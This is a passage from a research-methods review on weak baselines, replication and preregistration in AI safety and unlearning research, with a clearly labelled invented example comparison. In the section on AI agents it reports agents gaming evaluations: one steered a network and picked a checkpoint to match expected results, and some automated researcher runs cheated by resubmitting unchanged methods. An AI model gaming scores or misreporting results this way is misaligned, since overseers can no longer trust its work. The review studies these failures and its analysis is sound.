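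Shen and Li think the people who produced the SalUn checkpoints used a different list of forget-set images, which the release does not document. The CIFAR-10 results support this. Of the 55 models that failed, 54 had the wrong accuracy only on the forget set, while their retain and test accuracies matched almost exactly. If the models had loaded incorrectly, all three figures should have been wrong.

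The explanation fits Unlearning Comparator less well. Six of its ten SalUn models failed on the forget set, and six failed on the retained classes. The forget set is a single class, so it is harder to see how a different list of images could have caused the failures. Shen and Li note that the failure is broader in this release but do not explain it.

The two SalUn checkpoints that reproduced are included in the total of 263, so the text's statement that no SalUn checkpoint enters any later count is not quite right. One of them also accounts for one of the four verdict changes above the background variation. After the refit, its accuracy on the retained classes rose from 0.9497 to 0.9856, past a pass mark of 0.95.

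Those two models moved by 2.5 points on average, so the missing ones might have moved a lot too. Shen and Li could have tested part of this. They could not reproduce the forget-set accuracy that the pass mark requires, but the retain and test accuracies of 54 CIFAR-10 models were available and correct. On test accuracy, 40 of 221 checkpoints (18%) moved. Including the 54 SalUn models would put the share between 15%, if none of them moved, and 34%, if all of them did.

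### Decisions before and after the results

Shen and Li wrote preregistration files for several parts of the audit and included them in the paper's code archive. They name no public registry, so readers can compare the plans with the results but have to take Shen and Li's word for when the plans were written.

| When | What they decided |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2026 | The protocol for the MU-Bench CIFAR-100 models, the margin of 1.2 points, and the checks that would block a result |
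| 6 September 2026 | The settings for a separate test of compressed models, and the smallest effect it could detect |
| After seeing some results | A different way of preparing the images for the refit; ten refits per checkpoint instead of one; the addition of the CIFAR-10 models from MU-Bench; no verdict on the average for bad teaching |

The change in image preparation had the largest effect. Their first version cropped images as for testing, but the original statistics came from images randomly cropped and flipped as for training. They noticed the error because a model that had never unlearned anything lost 2.55 points of accuracy. Fixing it cut the largest average shift from 5.02 points to 2.47 and changed gradient ascent's average from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.83. The fix was post hoc, but any careful researcher should make it, and they print the old figures beside the new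 ones.

They adopted ten refits after a preregistered check failed. The number of checkpoints past the margin on a single refit varied more with the number of images than they had allowed for. With only eight refits, no checkpoint could have passed their strictest statistical correction. The two extra refits made that correction usable and removed one checkpoint from the list. The extra refits could not have added any, because a checkpoint had to exceed the margin on every refit.

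The late addition of the CIFAR-10 models deserves more caution. They make up 150 of the 221 checkpoints and account for both verdict changes that met every test. Shen and Li do not say whether they planned to include them from the start. The addition did not inflate the overall share of checkpoints that moved, because movement was more common in the original CIFAR-100 group (20 of 71 after eight refits).

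The preregistration also kept them from claiming that the statistics alone could reveal which data a model had been asked to forget. To guard against false alarms, they swapped one set of retained images for another and allowed at most one of eight models to react. Four did, so they report the test as failed.

### Other papers and other kinds of model

To find out how often researchers document the stored statistics, Shen and Li searched the text of 52 unlearning papers they had collected and kept the 42 that used the word "unlearn" at least 15 times. Of these, 19 used networks with batch normalization and compared them with a retrained reference, and only four, including *PURGE*, mentioned the statistics. Shen and Li had earlier reported no mentions in a search of 14 papers, but they withdrew that claim after widening the search. The papers are a convenience sample, and a team may have handled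 the statistics consistently without writing about it.

Shen and Li accept the objection that an auditor should judge a model as published, because people will use that version. They suggest that developers keep the published statistics and add one line stating how far each result moves under a named refit. Ten refits of one checkpoint take less than 40 minutes on part of a graphics processor. Shen and Li also looked for a shortcut to predict which checkpoints' results would move, such as measuring how far the weights had changed, but none worked for every method.

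Two releases of small image classifiers are a narrow basis for conclusions about the field, and only one release includes the retrained references that motivated the question. The results do not carry over to language models such as those trained on TOFU, because language models normally use layer normalization or a close relative, which calculates its statistics from each input and stores no running averages.

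Other stored numbers could cause a similar problem in any kind of network. To compress a model's activations to 8-bit numbers, for example, someone has to fit a scale for each set of activations on sample data. In the test preregistered on 6 September, Shen and Li refitted these scales on retained data for 118 image classifiers, including 47 transformers without batch normalization, and no accuracy changed by more than 1.2 points.

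## How often conclusions depend on the baselines

Shen and Li's audit covers only small image classifiers. Nobody seems to have counted how often better baselines would overturn conclusions in AI safety as a whole. Several published percentages measure other things but could be mistaken for such a count.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

| Rate | A paper counts if | Measured for AI safety? |
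|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | Its new method competed with a badly chosen or badly tuned alternative | Partly, for a few kinds of method |
| No possible rerun | Outsiders lack the code, data or computing power | Partly, for unlearning in image classifiers |
| Changed results | A rerun gives a clearly different number | Only for particular sets of models |
| Reversed conclusions | The claimed winner no longer wins | No |

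One of these rates can be high while another is low. A comparison between pooled feature probes and last-token baselines might give the same numbers on every rerun and still be unfair. Shen and Li's refit changed many forget-set accuracies, but no two methods switched rank on that measure. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly, the best newer algorithm still beat it, but by less.

Suppose that 60 of 100 papers have weak baselines, and that a stronger baseline would reverse the conclusion in a quarter of those. If the other 40 conclusions hold, 15 of the 100 would reverse. Quoting 60% as the rate of false conclusions would overstate it by a factor of four.

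### Counts within AI safety

The closest count of weak baselines comes from Chew and colleagues, who found that most earlier unlearning benchmarks for image-and-text models used the same setting for every method. Shen and Li surveyed 42 unlearning papers, but they counted how many left a detail undocumented, not how many used weak baselines.

The evidence is better on whether outsiders could rerun the experiments. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) looked for the code behind 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024. They found it for 28 (57.1%) and could not find it for 15 (30.6%). The other six were theoretical. Of the 28 papers with code, 12 had full instructions, 14 had partial instructions and two had none. (The introduction gives the share with incomplete or missing instructions as half, but these figures add up to 57%.) Of the 43 non-theoretical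 papers, 12 (28%) came with code and full instructions.

These figures show what was available, not whether running it reproduced the published results. A skilled team can sometimes rebuild a method without the code, and well-documented code can still give different numbers. Li and colleagues also ran 23 unlearning methods in six scenarios and found that even leading methods did well in some and badly in others. But they used the settings from each original paper throughout. Settings chosen for forgetting random images may work poorly for forgetting a whole class, so this result can't be used to count reversed conclusions either.

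In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8%. One person coded all ten papers without a second coder to check the work, and that person was also proposing new research norms based partly on the result. Navaie acknowledges the pilot's limits and states that the full study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is registered on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The full study was unfinished when the pilot appeared.

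The measure would miss most replications even with a larger sample, because they come after publication. Qi and colleagues' reruns, for example, came after the first TAR paper, so it could not have cited them. Navaie's figure suggests that outsiders rarely check alignment researchers' claims before publication. It is weak evidence of how many claims outsiders check later, and it doesn't measure how many would hold up.

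Some of those later checks are under way. Second Look Research ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 to replicate AI safety papers. The fellows found that some code was incomplete or unreleased, and that some settings differed from those in the paper. They report that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5, but have not given an overall success rate.

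### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

The most useful comparison from outside AI safety is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which measured both how often baselines were weak and how often conclusions reversed. It reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations for flowing liquids and gases. These papers usually claim that a neural network finds an acceptable solution faster than a standard numerical solver.

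McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The standard solver must also be efficient for the equation being solved. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure about a rule, they counted it as satisfied. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains.

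They then reran ten of the results with stronger baselines. In nine cases, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one. In seven, it also beat the machine-learning solver. The other three conclusions held even though the original comparisons had been unfair.

If those ten papers were typical of the 60, we could multiply the two rates:

$$0.79 \times 0.70 \approx 0.55$$

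About 55% of the 76 claims would then reverse. But with only ten reruns, the 95% interval for the 70% runs from about 40% to 89%, so the share that would reverse could be anywhere from 31% to 70%. The ten were also not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers about simpler problems in one or two dimensions. For six papers, they called the solver inefficient because they had replicated the result and found a much better baseline, so the two rates multiplied here are not independent.

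### Understated baselines in reinforcement learning

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding some of its answers. The baseline in these papers is the same model before training. For most of the seven, they found the reported baseline was well below the score in the model's official release or in a standardised evaluation. In "quite a few cases", the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when evaluated properly. They suggest that poor prompts, answer formats or sampling settings had lowered the baseline scores.

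*Spurious Rewards* reported that a mathematics model improved by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 28.8 points with correct ones. The paper put the model's starting score at about 49%, but Chandak and colleagues put it at 64.3%. Measured from the higher baseline, random rewards would add about 6 points and correct rewards about 14. Correct rewards still help more, since both runs started from the same model. But the surprising part of the claim is weaker, because random rewards would achieve less than half the gain of correct ones instead of three quarters.

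That calculation assumes that a better evaluation would leave the trained model's score unchanged. If it added 15 points to both scores, the gain would still be 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, which they believed the papers had not released. Their analysis is good evidence that the reported gains are uncertain, but it doesn't show how many of the seven conclusions are wrong.

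### Why these rates don't transfer to AI safety

The 79% from fluid simulation is hard to apply to unlearning, partly because "weak" has a clearer meaning for fluid solvers. Researchers can fix the accuracy and measure the time. In unlearning, they disagree about which measure to use, and the choice can decide which method comes first, as it did in Dorna and colleagues' two rankings.

The baselines differ too. Fluid solvers have had decades of development, and choosing the best one takes expertise that a machine-learning team may not have. The baselines in an unlearning paper are often only a few years old, so a neglected baseline that is 100 times better seems unlikely, which should make reversals rarer. But the gaps between methods can be small, as Lee and colleagues found for LoRA, and small gaps are easy to reverse. I don't see how to tell in advance which effect is larger, so the fluid-simulation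 rate isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

The rate from reinforcement learning has an extra problem, since Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention. Surprising results get more attention, and an understated baseline can make a result surprising.

### Which papers get rerun

Replicators often choose a paper because they doubt it. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would replicate safety research, lists five criteria for choosing papers, including whether the paper seems unlikely to replicate or generalise. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it makes the team's failure rate a bad estimate of the field's. The plan's author warns that a team told to find papers that fail will find them, and considers letting the community vote on which papers to replicate. The author expects most replications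 to find no more than two very minor issues.

Publication can add a second bias, because failed replications are news and successful ones may seem to repeat what readers already know. zroe1, in *zroe1's Shortform*, reported that a popular paper on the forum LessWrong was "mostly false" and got good statistics only from a very specific evaluation. A post saying that the same paper was fine would probably have drawn less interest. Conferences may have the opposite bias. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues for a dedicated place to publish such work, which suggests that critiques are currently hard to publish there.

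We can see how much this matters with a little arithmetic. Let $r$ be the true share of papers whose conclusions would reverse, and $s$ the share of reversals among published replications. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times a \times b$$

where $a$ is how many times likelier replicators are to choose a paper that would reverse than one that wouldn't, and $b$ is how many times likelier they are to publish a reversal than a confirmation. Suppose $r$ is 20%, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 2. The odds rise from 1 in 4 to 3 in 2, so 60% of published replications would report a reversal. If reversals were half as likely to appear instead, so that $b$ is 0.5, the published share would be 27%.

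TAR, RepNoise and the feature probes are useful examples of how a comparison can go wrong. But researchers had a reason to examine each of them closely, so we can't learn how common the problem is by counting such cases.

### A random sample of 50 papers

To get a usable estimate of how often conclusions depend on the baselines, replicators must choose papers without regard to whether anyone doubts them. Transparent Replications, a psychology project, picks recent papers at random from leading journals for this reason. A similar study of AI safety could list every paper from one year of a few named conferences that proposes a safety or unlearning method and claims it beats a baseline. The replicators would draw 50 at random and write down each paper's main claim. They would then tune the original baselines, add any obvious missing one, check whether the new method still performed best, and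 publish all 50 outcomes.

Fifty papers would give a rough answer:

| Conclusions that reverse | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 37–63% |

This sample is large enough to distinguish a field in which one conclusion in ten reverses from one in which half do, but too small to compare unlearning with tamper resistance. Halving the width of the interval would require about 200 papers.

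Papers that nobody can rerun could cause more uncertainty than the sample size. Suppose the replicators can't rerun 15 of the 50 papers, and seven of the other 35 conclusions reverse. The reversal rate is 20% among the papers they tested, but across all 50 it could be from 14%, if none of the untested conclusions would reverse, to 44%, if all of them would. Replacing the 15 with papers that are easier to rerun would hide this uncertainty, and papers with missing code may well differ from the rest. The replicators should keep the 15 in the sample and report them separately.

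Tuning baselines for 50 papers would be expensive because it means thousands of training runs. This is one reason people are interested in AI agents that can do some of the work.

### AI agents as replicators

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from well-known papers. Faraday receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it. It directs a larger coding model that writes much of the code. If the original experiment is too big, Faraday has to design a faithful smaller version. A language model scores the results, and by those scores Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training.

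More important for an audit, the ethics statement reports that Faraday failed on several results that Falck and colleagues are confident the original researchers obtained rigorously and reported honestly. They say its failures are not evidence of fundamental problems in the original work. Faraday may have failed because an hour on part of a processor is too little.

The scoring is also poorly suited to catching errors. The judge sees the original figure and gives credit for matching it, supporting the paper's claim, running a faithful experiment and showing scientific integrity. An agent trained on such scores has some incentive to confirm what the paper reported. In one task, the GPT-5.5 agent steered a network toward the expected behaviour and then selected a checkpoint that showed it. The judge is also imperfect. On tasks where two versions of it disagreed most, its rankings correlated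 at only 0.19 with those of human experts, although the experts' rankings correlated at only 0.30 with one another.

Other agents often fail even when they have the original code, data and weights. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested four agents on the central claims of machine-learning papers. The best reproduction rate was 41% with those materials and 15% when the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper. If 90% of published results are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the others, it will fail on about 63 papers in 100, and only ten of those failures will involve an unsound result. A failure by such an agent is therefore little more than a reason for a person to look at the paper.

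*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows how people can sort these failures. An agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at one conference. It failed to reproduce 85 (64%), but 68 of those needed no action from the papers' authors, for reasons such as private data or experiments that take too long to run. Three of the 48 successful checks still raised questions, which can happen when a script recreates a table from saved numbers without rerunning the experiment that produced them. Human reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers and closed them all after the authors responded, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

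In a much larger effort with less human review, participants used coding agents for 19 days in July and August 2026 to check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the 2,226 papers had at least one verified claim, including 266 papers that the agents reproduced in full, and 23% had at least one claim that was falsified or contested. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants chose their own papers and an automated judge gave the verdicts.

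The 23% is the share of papers with at least one rejected claim, not the share with wrong conclusions. The organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper. If agents tested all 16 and wrongly rejected 1.6% of sound claims, 23% of flawless papers would have at least one claim rejected. Dong and colleagues report one such mistake. The organisers withdrew a verdict against a paper because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

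Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on original research instead of replication, but some of the failures they saw would also matter in an audit. The researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dismissed hypotheses after testing them only on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. An agent that did this in an audit would report too many failed replications. The study covered only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and newer models may do better.

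Agents may be more useful for tuning baselines than for judging whole papers. Tuning is mostly engineering, with a fixed score to improve and a budget that people can set in advance. If an agent finds settings that make an old method beat the new one, a person can check the result by rerunning those settings with new random seeds. An agent that finds no such settings may have searched too narrowly, so its failure wouldn't prove that the new method is better.

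### A human baseline that could not iterate

Studies of AI agents also need fair baselines. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, saw their scores and improved their methods. The best methods also reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had never seen, so the improvement over the untrained models seems real.

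The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but had no chance to see its score and revise it. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, but it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while there were only about four human ideas per problem. If human and agent scores followed the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still be expected to beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations.

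The scoring rule also put first attempts at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one of them showed no improvement. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. An agent could see which benchmark had caused a zero and try again.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human methods were not iterated on and that picking the best of many noisy scores gives the agents an advantage, and they say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% that cheated, in some cases by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In the abstract, they write only that the human methods "underperform the best AAR methods" (AAR stands for automated alignment researcher),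 though they do call the human methods one-shot. To find out whether the agents are better researchers, they could let people revise their ideas with the same feedback and number of attempts, or compare the human ideas with each agent's first proposal.

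## Preregistering the comparison set

Shen and Li wrote plans in advance for parts of their audit, and Betley and colleagues preregistered 48 questions. Researchers who propose a new method rarely specify in advance the baselines they will compare it with. If they did, readers could tell which baselines, settings and exclusion rules the researchers had chosen before seeing any results.

### Early attempts in machine learning

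Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for bringing it to natural language processing (NLP), where they found only four papers that mentioned it. They drafted forms for several kinds of paper. The form for engineering experiments covers hypotheses, parameter settings, data, measures and hardware, but has no question about baselines.

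They also recommended registered reports, in which reviewers judge a plan before the experiments and the journal promises to publish whatever the results are. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues tried this in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers submitted papers without results and ran the experiments after acceptance. The organisers hoped that reviewers would pay less attention to who had the best score and that failed ideas would still get published.

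The workshop did publish some failed ideas. Its proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), contain 23 completed papers, and at least four of the abstracts report that the proposed idea did not work. For example, three mechanisms borrowed from the cerebellum did not make a network significantly harder to fool, and a partly quantum system failed to learn two Atari games. Other abstracts report success, including a new best score in video generation.

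The workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these failures would otherwise have gone unpublished. Accepted plans could also still fail to lead to a paper in the proceedings, as happened with one contributed talk on antagonistic agents in Markov games. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques et al., 2021) lists ten accepted proposals for the 2021 edition and explains that the second review checks whether researchers made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments.

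Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a template that covers baselines. Researchers fill it in twice. Before training any model, they record the question, the data, the measures and the baselines. After training and tuning, but before using the test set, they record the final model, its settings and seeds, and any changes since the first form. The forms need only a trustworthy date, not a reviewer's approval.

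Six PhD students tried the template on a task about predicting depression in teenagers. The trial left out the question about baselines because the students were not expected to know the literature, so that part remains untested. Just after using the template, which is designed to prevent misuse of test data, the students were asked what they would do if their test score were disappointing. Three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if they did not report it fully.

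The template also has no question about how much tuning each baseline will get. Jessica Hullman writes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post about the project, that researchers commonly put more effort into methods they are invested in, usually without meaning to. A team could name a strong baseline on the form, run it at default settings and still follow its plan.

### Registering a study for the next language model

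Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. This is hard to arrange with a language model, because researchers can try a published model as often as they like before registering anything. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that has not been released. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it, and run the main analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

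The main concern is studies that use a language model to label data. A researcher can keep changing the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion, which is a form of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). Researchers can't tune a prompt this way on a model that is not available yet.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared on OpenRouter, a service for accessing many models, after the registration date. They excluded small versions and special-purpose models, such as those for code. If several models came out together, only the first one listed would count. They advise others to add minimum standards, such as a benchmark score, and to decide in advance what to do about a new family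 of models.

They also fixed a rule for invalid outputs. An output was invalid if it did not contain exactly one of the allowed labels, or if a batch had the wrong number of answers. They reran each invalid output once with the same settings and dropped it if it failed again. If more than half of a model's outputs were invalid, they did not use its results and moved on to the next model.

To test the idea, the researchers chose two tasks in which any positive finding would be false. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers assumed none were written by AI, and counted it as a successful hack if a model labelled 3% or more as AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so choosing it in 53% or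 more of the pairs counted as a hack. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models.

| Task | Hacks on one model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

For the preregistered run, they registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later.

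In the food diary task, the base rate for reaching 53% was 24% (44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and prompt). After a hack on one model, the next model reached 53% in 27% of cases (12 of 44), so finding a prompt that worked on an old model was almost no help on a new one, which is what the protocol is supposed to achieve. Most of the remaining false results probably came from the low threshold, since flipping a coin 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time. In the peer review task, hacks seemed to carry over somewhat, with a rate of 26% after an earlier hack compared with 12% overall.

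The exclusion rule apparently removed 38 of the 100 answers behind the highest result in the food diary task, since 62.9% matches 39 out of 62. If Thomas and colleagues had chosen a limit of 30% invalid outputs instead of 50%, the rule would have excluded that result. They set the limit before the main test, so they could not have chosen it to remove an unwelcome result from that test.

From a random date in the study period, the median wait for a new model was 10 days. Unlearning researchers might wait longer because they need published weights. Settings often do not transfer between models, so they would also have to retune every method on the new one, and their plan would have to specify the tuning procedure instead of the settings. Creating a new forget set is a simpler way to get untouched data. For a benchmark like TOFU, researchers could invent more authors after registering.

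### A check that nobody connected

Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could register a plan by saving a dated copy in their code repository. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes a project that did this. For three months, an AI agent under Lu's direction tested ideas from physics for making language models smaller. The project saved its predictions in a public repository before collecting pilot data. An idea passed only if its effect exceeded the noise in the baseline by three standard deviations across at least three seeds.

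The project also had a small program meant to enforce preregistration by blocking any command that built or published a paper unless a registered plan was older than the final results. The program would run only if one of the project's settings files listed it, and when Lu checked on 22 September 2026, none of them did. Lu found no evidence that any of them ever had, but could not rule it out, because two of the files had no saved history and the program kept no record of its runs.

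The failure does not seem to have let a late plan through, since Lu reports that the plans for the first two pilots were in the repository well before the pilots ran. Lu calls the date "a record, not a gate" because people can still change a prediction, but the change leaves evidence. That evidence is stronger when an outside registry supplies the date, because a repository's own dates come from the author's computer and can be altered.

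Even a working check would not have caught the project's most serious error. When the agent measured how GPT-2-medium's attention fades with distance, an average of 84% of the positions it counted were meaningless padding. Removing the padding changed the best-fitting curve for most of the attention heads examined, which are the parts of the model that direct its attention. The correlation in one registered test that had passed fell from 0.52 to 0.05. The main verdict on the attention idea did not change, because the idea had failed a second registered test in which cutting off distant words raised perplexity by 96%, when the plan allowed less than 5%.

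Lu's list of past attempts may be more useful than the check. The project kept a public record of all 18 studies it finished, of which 17 were negative. The paper gives five of them full sections, and without the list readers would not know how many others there were.

### A protocol for an unlearning paper

The following protocol is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tested it as a whole, though many of its parts come from studies described above. It applies to the final comparison in a paper, after the researchers have finished developing their method.

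The researchers register both their list of baselines and the rule they used to choose them, so that someone else could apply the rule and get the same list. For example, the rule could include every method with public code that reached the top three of a named benchmark by a certain date. At least one baseline must be a simple alternative, such as gradient difference. If users will never have the weights, the researchers should also include a prompt or filter as a baseline.

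When tuning, the researchers try the same number of settings for every method and choose them in the same way. They have probably spent months tuning their own method, so they discard its old settings and start again on new data. Their experience will still help them choose a good range for it, so for the baselines they should start from ranges recommended by the inventors or a shared code library, and extend any range if the best value is at the end of it.

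*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) points out that researchers need only one working version to show that a technique can help, but would have to try every version to show that it doesn't. A claim to beat a baseline includes a claim of this harder kind, that no reasonable setting of the baseline does as well. Nobody can test every setting, but a stated budget narrows the claim to, say, 30 settings, which others can check or extend.

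The researchers choose settings with one measure and base their main claim on another. They compute the two measures on different forget-set data and report both.

**Utility.** The same minimum utility applies to every method, including the new one. If no setting of a method reaches the minimum, its best result stays in the table and counts as a failure. The researchers also report results for a slightly higher and a slightly lower minimum. Alternatively, they could use unlearning with control to bring all methods to the same utility.

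After choosing the settings, the researchers train every method again with the same number of new seeds, which they list in the plan.

Researchers preregister the smallest lead that would matter to someone choosing a method. The new method wins only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead is above that value. If the whole interval lies between minus that value and plus that value, the methods are practically equal. Any other result is inconclusive, unless the interval shows a clear win for the baseline.

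A table lists every method, run, question or output that the researchers left out, with the reason and any result. A separate log records the date of every change to the plan and whether the researchers had already seen the affected results.

### An invented comparison of three methods

Suppose a team has invented an unlearning method called Fade, whose strongest published competitor is Blur. Both methods are made up, as are all the results below, including those for gradient difference.

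| Part of the plan | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Main claim | On a model with 1 billion parameters, Fade leaves less recoverable knowledge than both baselines |
| Baselines | The top method with public code on a named benchmark (Blur), plus gradient difference as the simple alternative |
| Data | Newly invented authors, with separate groups for tuning and for the final test |
| Tuning | 30 random settings per method, and 10 more if the best value is at the end of a range |
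| Selection measure | Word overlap with the correct answers about the tuning authors, among settings that meet the minimum utility |
| Reported measure | Share of questions about the test authors answered correctly after the most successful of four relearning attacks |
| Minimum utility | 90% of the original score, both on the retain set and on a general-knowledge test |
| Seeds | Five new seeds per method |
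| Smallest difference that counts | 3 percentage points |

If $d$ is the difference between two methods' average scores, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations across the five seeds, the 95% interval is approximately

$$d \pm 2.31\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{5}}$$

If each method has a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval extends 2.9 points either way, so Fade has to lead by more than 5.9 points to win.

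| Method | Recoverable knowledge (lower is better) | Fade's lead, with 95% interval | Utility kept: retain set, general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade | 31% | | 93%, 96% |
| Blur | 38% | 7 points (4.1 to 9.9) | 94%, 97% |
| Gradient difference | 33% | 2 points (−0.9 to 4.9) | 91%, 92% |

The team's main claim requires Fade to beat every baseline. Fade beats Blur, but its comparison with gradient difference is inconclusive, so the team cannot make the claim. If the team had tested only Blur, it would have reported a clear success. Each additional baseline makes the claim harder to support, which gives the team a reason to include few of them, so the plan needs a rule for choosing baselines.

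Registering the minimum utility matters just as much, because gradient difference would fail a 92% minimum, leaving Fade as the only winner. Reporting results at other minimums would show readers how the minimum affects the outcome, although gradient difference might also have passed at 92% with a gentler setting.

The team also publishes what it left out:

| Left out | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
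| Fade's most aggressive setting | It kept only 71% of utility during tuning | Lowest word overlap of any setting |
| One run of Blur | A power cut stopped it, and the team used the next seed on its list | No score |
| Twelve test questions | They also appeared in the retain set | With them, Fade's lead over gradient difference is 2.4 points instead of 2.0 |

The first two exclusions follow rules in the plan. The team discovered the duplicate questions after seeing the results, so it also records their exclusion in the log of deviations. Leaving them out is reasonable and doesn't change the verdict.

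The team can run more seeds until the comparison with gradient difference becomes clear, but it has to label the extra runs as a follow-up. A team that adds seeds only when the result is disappointing, and stops as soon as it looks good, will find too many false wins.

### Exploratory work

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart first worries that much good research has no hypothesis to register. For example, researchers who studied how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages could hardly have predicted which patterns would be interesting. Zeny replies that researchers need not register exploratory work, as long as they call it exploratory.

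This reply works for most of an unlearning project. Fade's developers can try anything while developing the method, and can publish an early version with a few informal comparisons. They need a plan only when they want to claim that Fade is better than its competitors. Socart also argues that if reviewers come to prefer registered studies, students will choose safe questions with predictable answers. This objection is harder to answer. Zeny would welcome more confirmatory research, but a field that still lacks good unlearning methods also needs risky ideas.

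Socart also argues that some freedom to change course can prevent worse behaviour. Researchers who expected one technique to win, but find that another does, can publish that result or keep looking for datasets on which their favourite wins. A strict plan might encourage them to keep looking. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to reclassify a registered study as exploratory. Under the proposed protocol, the team would record the reclassification in the log of deviations and keep the original comparison in the paper.

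### Cost

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that preregistration has added little work to their own projects, because researchers have to write down most of the details anyway. For an unlearning paper, running the experiments is a bigger burden than filling in the form. Fade's plan requires 90 to 120 tuning runs and 15 final ones. At about 15 minutes each, the time Dorna and colleagues give for a model of this size, these runs would take 26 to 34 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the 60 relearning attacks. Most research groups could manage this, but the same plan for a much larger model could require more computing power than they have.

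Søgaard and colleagues would limit preregistration to confirmatory studies in which a wrong result could do serious harm, such as those on medical or legal systems. They argue that other mistakes in NLP do little harm because researchers publish openly and correct one another quickly. This is a sensible way to decide which studies should follow the full protocol. If a developer will rely on an unlearning result when releasing the weights of a model that once held hazardous knowledge, a mistake may be impossible to undo because nobody can recall the copies. A paper that tests a new loss function on data about invented authors could reasonably use a shorter plan that covers only the baselines, the tuning budget and the utility rule.

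### Baselines published midway

New unlearning methods appear so often that a preregistered comparison set may be out of date before the experiments finish. The team should keep the registered comparison and add any new method separately, with the same tuning budget and clearly labeled as a later addition. If the new method replaced a registered baseline, readers could not tell whether it was easier to beat.

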